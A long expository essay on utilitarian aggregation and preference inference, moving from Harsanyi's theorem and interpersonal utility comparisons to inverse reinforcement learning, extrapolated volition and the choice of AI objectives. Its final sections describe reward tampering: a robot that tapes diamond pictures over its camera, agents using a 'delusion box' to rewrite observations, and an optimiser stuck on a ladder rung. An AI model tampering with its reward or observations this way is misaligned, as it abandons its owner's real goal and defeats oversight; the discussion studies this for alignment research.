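The first toss has an expected score of x/2. In the second, the heads outcome differs from two bad holidays only for Ann, so the overall ranking must follow hers. She finds a middling holiday as good as a 60% chance of a good one, which makes this outcome worth 0.6w. By the same reasoning, the tails outcome is worth 0.5v. The two tosses are equally good, so x/2 = (0.6w + 0.5v)/2, and

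x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

If w is 0.7 and v is 0.3, two middling holidays score 0.57. But the premises don't determine w and v, so one overall ranking that meets them can favour X in the first example and another can favour Y. Anyone with an overall ranking that meets the premises is already using some exchange rate between Ann and Ben, but the theorem doesn't establish which rate is right.

An egalitarian can reject the step with the two coin tosses. The first toss guarantees that Ann and Ben end up equally well off if their holidays matter equally to them, while the second guarantees that one ends up worse off. If equality matters in itself, the first toss is better even though each person's prospects are the same. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise on grounds of fairness. When two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems better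 than giving it to one of them outright, but expected utility theory ranks the options equally.

Greaves also reports an objection from Mongin and d'Aspremont, who argue that people are authorities on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. If everyone prefers a lottery because of false beliefs about its odds, their agreement is a poor reason to call the lottery better. This objection is weaker for considered preferences, because idealisation corrects the false beliefs first.

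### Whether the sum measures welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that the theorem supports utilitarianism even if its premises are true. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Sen's complaint that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". The utilities in the sum are whatever numbers represent people's choices between lotteries, whereas Bentham wanted to add up happiness.

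Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and that Ann and Ben are both cautious about it. When they choose between lotteries, each maximises the expected square root of his or her own well-being. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives Ann 49 and Ben 36. Total well-being is 100 under the first and 85 under the second, so a classical utilitarian picks the first. If the two utilities have equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is 10 + 0 = 10 for the first and 7 + 6 = 13 for the second, so the second ranks higher. A prioritarian, who thinks benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, could reach the same result by adding square roots of well-being for moral reasons.

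*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) explains that the objection rests on treating von Neumann–Morgenstern theory as ordinal. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery leaves the lotteries in the same order, so the cubed numbers represent the same preferences, although they no longer have the convenient expected-utility form. Someone who claims that the uncubed numbers measure welfare therefore needs a reason beyond the preferences.

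Greaves replies that the dispute is a "semantic storm in a teacup". If "well-being" had no exact meaning before decision theory, there was no fact about whether utilitarians wanted to add well-being or its square root. Harsanyi could then use lotteries to give the word an exact meaning and ask whether utilitarianism is true in that sense. Fleurbaey and Mongin instead begin with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the classical sum, because they think only an independent standard can show whether the theorem bears on utilitarianism.

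The objection is stronger against a hedonist than against a defender of the preference account. A hedonist who accepts Edgeworth's curve of pleasure already has a quantity to add, and attitudes to risk can distort it. On the preference account, choices between lotteries are among the few ways to tell how strong a preference is, so Greaves's reply is more persuasive. But her reply concerns only the spacing of one person's utilities, and she deliberately sets aside how one person's units of utility compare with another's.

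### Three proposals for a common scale

In Harsanyi's own proposal, an impartial observer imagines that he has an equal chance of being anyone in society and asks which outcome he would prefer. This doesn't by itself determine how to scale one person's utilities against another's. With an even chance of being Ann or Ben, the observer expects a utility of 0.5 from X and 0.4 from Y, but doubling Ben's numbers raises the expected utility of Y to 0.8.

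Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes how Harsanyi tried to compare utilities across people. An observer imagines living each person's life so completely that he takes on that person's preferences. Harsanyi called this condition the similarity postulate and defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. The observer then uses conversion ratios to put everyone's utilities into one unit.

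Ann's preferences rank her own prospects and Ben's rank his, but we can't tell from either ranking whether it is better to be Ann in X than Ben in Y. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks whose preference could settle this. A bystander might prefer to be Ben because he finds Ben's life nobler, even if Ben is worse off. If he prefers Ann's life because he judges her better off, he has already made the comparison, so his preference can't justify it.

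Gandjour also discusses Matthew Adler's objection that an observer born in 1980 cannot imagine having been born in the first century BC without imagining being someone else. Adler proposes that the observer feel unreserved sympathy for each person instead of imagining being that person. This is easier to imagine, but the observer may overrule what people want for themselves, whereas Harsanyi insisted that a person's own preferences define her interests.

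A simpler proposal, the zero-one rule, assigns 1 to the top of each person's preference ranking and 0 to the bottom. Hausman argues that anyone who equates welfare with preference satisfaction must accept it. If Ann and Ben are each at the bottom of their own rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so on this view neither can be worse off than the other. The rule requires each person's utility to have a maximum and a minimum, and Hausman thinks few people's preferences come close to meeting that requirement.

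Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range also gives odd results. Suppose Ann's utilities span 4 units and Ben's span 1. Option X gives Ann 1/4 of her range, and option Y gives Ben 0.8 of his, so Y ranks higher. Then Ben reads a novel and imagines a life far better than any he had thought of, which stretches his range to 4 units. Y now gives him only 0.8/4 = 0.2 of his range, so X ranks higher, even though his feelings about X and Y haven't changed. A reader discussing the article on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that the rule would give a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best the same weight as a human's, at least if bacteria have preferences that count.

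Hausman thinks these results count against the preference account, not against his reasoning about how to compare people under it. A defender of the account can answer that the strength of a preference is a psychological fact in addition to how its object ranks. But the defender then has to find a way to measure that strength in different people, which brings back the original problem.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed taking the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice as one unit, with the same weight for everyone. People cannot detect very small differences in pleasure. Someone may find two cups of coffee equally good when one contains a few more grains of sugar, yet notice the difference between the first and last cups in a long series where each is slightly sweeter than the one before. Tomasik mentions Ng's further claim that once we allow for these limits of perception,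 von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does represent Bentham's happiness.

The unit has a clear meaning, and an experimenter could try to measure it. Its weakness is the assumption that every noticeable step matters equally. If Ann can distinguish 100 levels between agony and bliss and Ben can distinguish only 40, moving Ann from agony to bliss counts 2.5 times as much as moving Ben. But Ben's agony might be just as bad as hers, and he might have fewer steps only because he is worse at telling similar feelings apart. A person who trained herself to notice finer differences would also count for more in the sum without feeling any better or worse.

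### Whether the brain could supply the scale

People compare one person's wants with another's whenever they choose a restaurant for a group. *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* (Soutschek, Burke and colleagues, 2024) investigates how the brain does this. William Haseltine's *How Your Brain Makes Utilitarian Decisions* describes the study's procedure.

The 46 participants rated foods, and the researchers picked a preferred food A and a less preferred food B for each of them. In a brain scanner, the participants first chose between different quantities of A and B for themselves. They then predicted the choices of two other people, who had opposite preferences between the foods. They saw +10 after each correct prediction and −10 after each wrong one, and over 312 trials they learned what each person liked.

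In the final task, participants divided food between the two people. In one choice, they could give 1A to the first person and 5B to the second, or 5A to the first and 1B to the second. The researchers didn't tell participants how to choose or reward them for particular choices. According to a press release in Scimex's *The brain's reward system works to make others happy, not just ourselves*, participants also allocated food to themselves, but this conflicts with Haseltine's account of the task.

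Soutschek and colleagues used support vector regression, a statistical method that learns to predict a quantity from activity at many points in the brain at once. The same pattern of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented how strongly the other people preferred each option and, during the allocation task, their combined utility. According to Haseltine, a different pattern in this region represented the participants' own preferences. The researchers conclude that people can behave as if they were maximising a utilitarian sum, and that they do so by placing other people's preferences on a common scale.

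The allocation task also involves a question that the scanner cannot settle. Let p be the value of one unit of A to the first person and q the value of one unit of B to the second, and suppose that each further unit adds the same amount. The two options are then worth p + 5q and 5p + q, so the second is better exactly when p is greater than q. Earlier choices by the two people might show that the first would trade three units of B for one of A, and that the second would trade three of A for one of B. Those rates stay the same if we double every value for the second person, so we cannot tell from them whether p is greater than q, and the participant has to supply that comparison.

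A biased participant could also have a common scale in her brain. Suppose she thinks one person's wants matter half as much as the other's. Activity in her prefrontal cortex might track the weighted sum perfectly, and her choices would follow from it, but the weights would still be unfair. *Do our brains make us utilitarians*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the general point that having a neural scale for comparison does not make its results morally right. A scan of the participant can show the weights she uses, but not how much either person would benefit from the food.

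People may not add utilities when the stakes differ. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* reports an experiment in which participants divided harm between one person and a group of three or four. They preferred to cause more total harm rather than make the one person suffer disproportionately.

A more direct approach is to scan Ann and Ben. A hedonist with a well-validated marker of pleasure could compare how much it rises in each of them. But brain scanners usually measure changes in blood oxygen, which vary with a person's blood vessels as well as with neural activity. Even a perfect recording of neurons would not show whether equal activity in two brains means equal pleasure. That would be a reasonable assumption for Ann and Ben if their brains and reports were similar, but not for Ann and an animal with a very different brain, such as an octopus.

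Preferences are harder to compare across people. In *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek found that value-related brain activity depends on how a person compares options. Some people may judge each option as a whole, while others compare prices and quality separately. The same increase in activity could therefore mean different things in two people.

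Tomasik compares the brain to an electorate, which suggests counting neural votes across people. He says a preference's weight depends on the size of the electorate as well as the margin of victory. This is a plausible account of urgency within one brain, but across brains it could give Ann's mild wish more weight than Ben's desperate one because she has more neurons.

### The utility monster and infinite preferences

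The choice of scale matters most when one individual's utilities are enormous. Nozick's utility monster gets more utility from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose there are 1,000 portions of food and 1,000 hungry people. A person gets 10 units of utility from one portion, while the monster gets 20 from every portion, however many it has eaten. Giving all the food to the monster produces 20,000 units and giving each person a portion produces 10,000, so a utilitarian must let the people starve.

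Hausman points out that this story makes no sense if utilities only rank outcomes, because one gain then can't be larger than another. If everyone's utility has the same range, the story makes sense, but feeding the monster no longer produces the most utility. If one portion moves each person halfway up her range, feeding everyone adds 500, while the monster can never add more than 1. If we count noticeable differences or neural votes instead, a being with very fine perception or a very large brain would again be a utility monster.

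Giving everyone's utilities the same range keeps the monster from outweighing the people, but it does so without any evidence about what the monster feels. If the monster does feel that much pleasure, a hedonist will say that the rule has mismeasured its welfare. Someone who believes in the monster's pleasure and would still feed the people should object instead to adding up well-being unweighted. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of each individual's well-being gets about 141 for the monster and 3,162 for the people, which favors feeding the people without understating the monster's pleasure.

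Preferences can produce even more extreme utilities than pleasure can. Someone who would refuse one second of torture even for eternal bliss seems to give torture a utility of minus infinity. Tomasik worries that this would swamp everyone else's preferences in a sum. A government maximizing the sum would have to let a million people die to spare her that second. Because a one-in-a-trillion chance of minus infinity is still minus infinity, her preference would also rule out any policy that carried the slightest risk of her torture. If every policy carried some risk, they would all score minus infinity and the sum could not rank them.

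This problem does not arise on the hedonic account, because nobody can feel infinite pain in one second. If the torture rates −10,000 and bliss rates 10 per second, about 17 minutes of bliss make up for it. A hedonist who considers extreme suffering especially serious might rate the torture at −10 million and require about 12 days. Tomasik notes that hedonists have much freedom in choosing these numbers, whereas preference utilitarians should generally respect what people say and do.

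Tomasik treats the preference as finite but extremely strong, which stops one person from dictating to everyone else. He supports this by pointing out that the brain's aversive reactions to torture are not infinitely more powerful than its positive reactions to happiness. But he still takes the preference seriously, partly because people who would accept the bargain in advance might change their minds during the torture. Few people say they would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss, and Tomasik thinks this asymmetry somewhat supports putting more weight on suffering.

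Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range also limits her influence, but it can leave her everyday preferences with almost no weight. Suppose her everyday outcomes run from 0 to 10 and torture scores −1,000,000. Her everyday outcomes then span about 0.00001 of her range. If another person's everyday outcomes also run from 0 to 10 but his worst outcome scores −90, they span 0.1 of his range. Because she is so much more afraid of torture, his preference counts about 10,000 times as much as hers when they disagree about where to build a park.

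## Inferring one person's utility function

The utilities for Ann and Ben were invented. To get real ones, a researcher has to infer a person's utility function. The interviewer who got 0.7 for an evening at home assumed that the woman's choices between gambles accurately reflected her preferences. But people often decide badly, so a researcher also has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. The evidence could come from her behaviour, her brain, or what she would conclude on reflection.

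### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which determines how much reward each situation or action yields, and produces behaviour that earns reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers often prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a reward function is usually shorter to write down, carries over to new surroundings and allows a machine to outperform the person it learned from. For example, if a program infers that a driver wants to reach the airport quickly, it can find a faster route than hers.

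The program needs some assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Many programs assume "noisy rationality", which means that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee 1, she picks tea with probability e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73. If she picks tea 73% of the time, the program can infer that the difference in value is 1. Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but not for mistakes that always go the same way. Harsanyi's smoker Jack wants to quit on reflection but smokes almost every time he has the chance, so the program would conclude that he greatly values smoking.

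Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could learn both what a person wants and what mistakes she makes, without being told what kinds of mistake to expect. They represent her wants as a reward function R, and her way of acting on them, mistakes included, as a planner p. The planner turns R into a policy π, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. The program explains her behaviour if it finds a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. They assume that it already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

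Suppose a friend offers Jack a cigarette and he takes it. Each row of the table explains why.

| How Jack chooses | Reward for smoking | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally: he picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rationally: he picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Without goals: he follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| As Harsanyi thinks: he adds 1 to whatever he craves, then picks the highest | −0.5 | 0 |

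The rational, anti-rational and goalless explanations also work for everything else Jack does. In the rational version, the action he would take in each situation has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. In the anti-rational version, each 1 becomes −1. Any reward function is compatible with Jack's behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and output what he does.

Listening to Jack doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. When he tells his doctor that he wants to quit, the anti-rational explanation would be that he is choosing the words that serve his goals worst. To believe Jack, we have to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want.

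Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward makes no important difference to one person's choices, and a program that has seen too few situations can observe more. But a machine that doesn't know the person's planner can do very badly. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it can expect and the most it could have expected. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

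### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit their data, but that rule gives little reason to reject the anti-rational Jack. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and absurd explanations like this one are very simple by that measure.

Every explanation has to generate Jack's whole policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The rational explanation is barely longer, because it adds only an instruction to award 1 point for following the policy and an instruction to pick the action with the most points. The anti-rational explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Reversing both the planner and the rewards in Harsanyi's explanation likewise produces one of about the same length, in which Jack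 wants the opposite of everything Harsanyi thinks he wants.

Harsanyi's explanation is also likely to be much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far craving distorts Jack's choices in every situation. It would have to describe people's other biases in the same detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details add information the policy does not contain, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. They don't claim to have proved this part. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which Harsanyi's explanation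 had the shortest code.

To choose between the explanations, a program needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must already share some of them, or they would not agree as often as they do about what others want. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational Jack, and assuming that they want something rules out the Jack with no goals. Preferring Harsanyi's Jack to the rational Jack requires a stronger assumption, such as that what a man says when calm is better evidence of what he wants than what he does during a craving.

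A defender of the preference account would accept that last assumption, but a hedonist would want one that connects behaviour to pleasure. So a researcher cannot infer Jack's utility function without taking a position on what utility is. Zhu similarly argues that no amount of behavioural or neural data identifies the right standard of welfare. This doesn't rule out inference, though. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions and enough data will determine the rest.

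Some of those assumptions could be about what happens inside a person's head. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. She wanted the money if her brain estimated her chances of winning from the cards and made her call because they were above 50%. She wanted Bob if her brain estimated her chances from his manner and made her call because they were below 50%. But a researcher could tell which she wanted only by knowing which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

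### The human reward function

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers whether an AI system meant to learn what people value should aim at the human reward function. Butlin defines this function as a person's innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions are good in this sense, and injury and illness are bad. But people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The disposition must be innate under this definition because learned values also affect later learning. For example, a child who has come to love her teacher's praise will learn from it.

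The reward function is an attractive target because people learn all their other values from it. If Jack had grown up in another country, he would love different books and friends, but his reward function would be much the same.

Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Butlin checks such a life against the goods on objective lists, and distrusts any target that gives a high score to the experience machine or to direct brain stimulation. A life rich in reward would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also contain good relationships, if high levels of social reward require real friends and family. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but psychologists have found that people want to learn, explore and play even without a further goal. Some theorists explain this by proposing that progress in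 learning is itself rewarding.

That proposal may not secure the goods on the list. Suppose a chess player's blunders fall from ten a game to six, and then to five. If the reward is the improvement, she gets 4 units and then 1, and nothing once she stops improving, however well she plays. She might get more reward by taking up a new game every month than by mastering one. Other rewards could make up for this, and Butlin suggests there may be rewards for achievement.

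Butlin also has three doubts about the target. One is about where the agent ends and its environment begins. In the textbook account, reward reaches the agent from outside, but a person's brain has to generate its own reward signals from what she sees, hears and feels. The computer scientist Andrew Barto therefore treats the learning agent as a kind of homunculus inside the mind. If he is right, a person could get as much reward over her life from an electrode in her brain as from having many friends.

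A defender could reply that the reward function should be defined over friendship rather than the signal. But an innate disposition can respond only to what reaches the senses, such as smiles, voices and touch, all of which skilled impostors could provide. The disposition alone therefore doesn't determine whether the reward is friendship or its outward signs, so much of the case for this target depends on Butlin's supposition that social reward requires real relationships.

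It is also unclear whether pleasure is the same thing as reward. A very pleasant life in the experience machine is full of reward if it is, but not necessarily if pleasure only signals reward or is one kind of reward among several.

Finally, people may not have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, each of which could use a different reward function. Reinforcement learning may even be a poor model of how people choose, in which case they might have no reward function at all. Better neuroscience could settle this doubt, but not whether the function should be defined over friends or over signals.

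### A hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, saw an opportunity in three brain systems that a 2011 review had distinguished. The Pavlovian system makes an animal approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. It is so rigid that animals walk towards food even when an experimenter makes the food recede as they approach. The model-free system stores how well each action has worked in the past. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and the cheese is then poisoned, this system still favours pressing, because it has stored the value of pressing but not the reason for it. The model-based system predicts and evaluates the result of each action, so it would stop the animal from pressing the lever.

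Muehlhauser suggested that people violate the axioms of expected utility because these systems disagree. On reflection, we might reject the Pavlovian and model-free systems as crude shortcuts, and what remained might be close to a utility function that the other two had hidden. His proposal supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, because it treats the output of particular systems as mistakes. It would fit Jack well if he smokes out of habit.

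In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Yudkowsky said he was suspicious of such a convenient answer, because somebody might then discover that love and friendship were in the discarded systems. Another reader raised a serious difficulty by asking where the model-based system gets its final goals. A planner can predict that one road leads to a meal and another to a beating, but it needs some reason to prefer the meal. If that reason comes from the Pavlovian system, discarding that system leaves the planner without final goals.

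The systems may also be hard to separate, since a plan has little effect on what people do unless it engages their more basic motives. And people can plan for goals they don't endorse, as when an addict plans ingeniously to get a drug he wishes he didn't want. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system used a coherent utility function.

### Values as learned concepts

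Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that an ordinary utility function records what people prefer but not why. For example, American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Landowners lost little that they cared about, but nobody could have worked that out from a bare list of preferences that included owning the air.

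Sotala proposes that people form concepts from situations in which they received rewards, and that human values are the concepts they have come to value for their own sake. The concepts carry positive or negative feelings, which can spread from one to another. Someone who has been attacked on a particular street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there. Culture also affects which concepts acquire which feelings. Sotala's proposal could explain how a creature that learns from reward comes to want something unpleasant. The woman with her father's letter may have learned to value honesty because honest people treated her well, and may still value it even when it makes her sad.

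An AI system could map the things that reward a person, then her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to rank outcomes. When it was unsure about an unfamiliar outcome, it could predict how much reward she would get from living in it and how she would then come to feel about it. If it relied on that prediction alone, it would favour forcing a brain electrode on her even if she refused it, since she would be glad afterwards. Sotala therefore proposes that the system also apply the person's values to its own actions. If rewriting her brain would violate her values, the system may not do it.

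This safeguard gives her present values priority, which the mathematics of reward does not require. The account does not resolve contradictions between values. Sotala suggests that the system could imitate how people think through a dilemma, but the order in which someone considers two dilemmas may affect her conclusions about both. The account also does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Sotala focuses on liking and sets aside wanting without liking, because liking seems closer to what matters to us, but describes this as a preliminary conjecture.

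### Confusing reward with value

Sotala identifies human values with the brain's value function, which predicts future reward. A state can therefore have a high value even if it brings little immediate reward. A person who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

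*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even slightly confusing reward with value can lead an optimiser to the worst possible result. Its example has three states, which we can illustrate with a mountaineer. In the valley her reward is 0 a day, and she waits an average of 100 days for good weather. She then spends a day climbing, which she dislikes (reward −1), and a day on the summit (reward 100) before returning to the valley.

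A full cycle takes 102 days on average and yields 99 units of reward, or about 0.97 a day. The value of a state is how much better off she is in the long run if she starts there instead of in the valley. Starting on the climb saves her 100 days of waiting, each worth about 0.97 units, so the climb's value is about 97. The last column of the table gives the scores a program would use if it mixed 97% reward with 3% value.

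| State | Reward | Value | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Summit | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Although the mixed scores look almost right, a program that chooses the mountaineer's itinerary to maximise the average score can choose the worst one. Suppose she can also stay on the climb for as long as she likes. The full cycle averages (1.9 + 100)/102 ≈ 1.0 a day, while staying on the climb scores 1.9, so the program keeps her there forever. Her true reward is then −1 a day, the lowest average possible. With these numbers, any mixture with more than about 2% value has this effect.

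The example depends on the most rewarding state being hard to revisit and on the agent being able to remain in an unpleasant but promising state. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this example, but they expect the problem to arise more widely. They cite an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave high scores for climbing the ladder, and the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

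Inferring rewards from choices can lead to this confusion because people choose with the future in mind. The mountaineer would rather spend today climbing than waiting in the valley, although waiting is more comfortable. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, a standard method of learning from their comparisons recovers value but no separate measure of reward.

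Sotala could reply that people often come to love the means to an end for their own sake. If the mountaineer enjoys climbing in this way, the reward for climbing isn't −1 after all. Sotala distinguishes values that would survive the loss of the original reward from those that would not, so we could ask whether she would still climb if she could never reach a summit. But she would have to imagine a different life to answer, so we would be asking about her considered preferences instead of measuring her brain.

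### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Harsanyi makes the same correction when Ron asks for the wrong medicine. But Yudkowsky would extrapolate much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

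A person's wish to be better can outweigh a firm decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the idea. Harsanyi would also exclude Fred's wish to kill Steve, but on moral grounds. Yudkowsky's reason depends on Fred's own aspirations, so it would not apply to a man who was content with his hatred.

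Three measures indicate how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only while he doesn't have one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to act where the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to cause it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The system shouldn't encourage us to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

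Yudkowsky does not specify the central step, the procedure that turns knowledge of Fred's brain into his volition. He calls it "something complicated" and observes that naming a procedure does not make it work. One could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the movement of its leaves and call the result his volition. Yudkowsky says that the procedure should follow people's own wishes about how their volition is extrapolated. But a programmer needs some initial procedure to find out those wishes, and different starting points could lead to different answers.

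The procedure also might not produce a complete utility function. If spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the system to stop or consult a programmer rather than guess. The man deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger might get no answer, since his extrapolated wish depends on whether he imagines the patient or the operation first.

### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong later began a research programme that starts from what a person already thinks rather than from an imagined wiser version of her. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison she makes in her mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. The theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out learning them, because they are part of how she thinks and not just how she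 behaves.

To find partial preferences, a researcher would ask short hypothetical questions, because a long discussion might create the preferences it was supposed to reveal. A program would record the strength of each preference, group similar ones together and extend them to situations the person had never considered. It would then put them on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about preferences would change the weights of the others.

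Suppose Jack's urge to smoke has a weight of 8 and his wish to be healthy a weight of 5. He also wishes he didn't have the urge. If that wish halves the urge's weight, health wins by 5 to 4, but if it reduces the weight by only a quarter, smoking wins by 6 to 5. So the program has to get the size of this adjustment right, even though Jack may never have thought about it. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple artificial agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

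Extending partial preferences to new situations is harder than adding them up. Someone may want there to be more happy minds in the universe without knowing which physical systems have minds, let alone happy ones. The program would have to work out what her concept of happiness applies to in cases where she can't. Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because familiar concepts can stop applying there. This guards against conclusions drawn from a crude formula, but it would also discount a novelist's refusal to enter the experience machine, even if she had thought about it for years.

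Armstrong expects different reasonable choices in the inference process to produce different utility functions, and hopes that all of these functions would avoid disaster. He doesn't claim that there is a single correct one. A cruel person's function will favor cruelty, unless her cruelty rests on a factual mistake or conflicts with her other preferences.

He also leaves open how to handle preferences about the procedure itself. People tend to resent being told what they really want. If the program reported that Jack's true preference was to quit, he might reject the result simply because a machine had produced it. His refusal is also a preference. The program could never finish its work if it gave that preference full weight, but ignoring it would mean overruling him about his own wishes.

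## Choosing what an AI system maximises

A designer who had inferred Jack's utility function would still have to decide how a machine should use it. She could build a device that scores how things are going for Jack and have the machine maximise the score. She could have the machine maximise whatever the function measures, as far as the machine can tell. Or she could leave the machine uncertain about what Jack wants and have it learn this over time. The three machines might behave alike for years, but they behave differently once they can alter their own sensors, because only some of them then have a reason to wirehead.

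### One robot, three objectives

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose task is to push a diamond into a goal area. At each time step, a program counts the diamonds that the robot's camera shows in that area and gives the robot that number as reward. But the robot can tape up to four small pictures of diamonds over its lens.

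In the formulas below, a is a plan, and h is a complete record of what the robot might do and observe if it followed the plan. A reward maximiser chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m),

where r_t is the reward it receives at step t. Diamonds do not appear in the formula.

A world-model agent uses the record to work out what has probably happened in the world. If z is a possible history of the world, including the diamond's true position, and U(z) is its utility, the agent maximises

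Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_z P(z | h) U(z).

A preference learner doesn't know which utility function is right. It assigns probabilities to several candidates, revises them as it learns about its owner, and maximises

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_z Σ_U P(z, U | h) U(z).

Suppose the robot has ten time steps. Delivering the diamond takes four of them, which leaves six steps with one diamond in view. Taping up four pictures and driving to the goal area takes six, which leaves four steps with four diamonds in view. The preference learner assigns an 80% probability to its owner wanting the diamond in the goal area and a 20% probability to her wanting a nearby rock there instead. A step with the right object in place is worth 1 and a step with the wrong object is worth −1. Asking her which object she wants takes one step.

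| Objective | Deliver the diamond at once | Ask the owner, then deliver | Tape pictures over the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| World-model agent | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Preference learner | 3.6 | 5 | 0 |

The reward maximiser covers its lens. If the world-model agent taped up the pictures, it would have a record of doing so, and its model would still place the diamond outside the goal area. The world-model agent delivers the diamond immediately, because nothing the owner could tell it would change its objective. The preference learner expects 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 from guessing and 5 from asking, so it asks.

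### From the delusion box to learned values

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a general version of the taped-over camera. Their "delusion box" lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and it would average r̄ without using the box. If it sets the box to pay 1 every time, it can expect at least p. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The box is therefore the better choice once

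p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. One that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure, but exploring could soon make it that confident.

Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't stop it from manipulating its own observations if the goal concerns what its sensors show. Ring and Orseau consider agents with access to a "delusion box", which lets them alter what they observe. They argue that a goal-seeking agent will use the box to produce the observations that count as success, and that an agent that tries to predict its observations will use it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from it. Ring and Orseau support most of these claims with arguments rather than full proofs.

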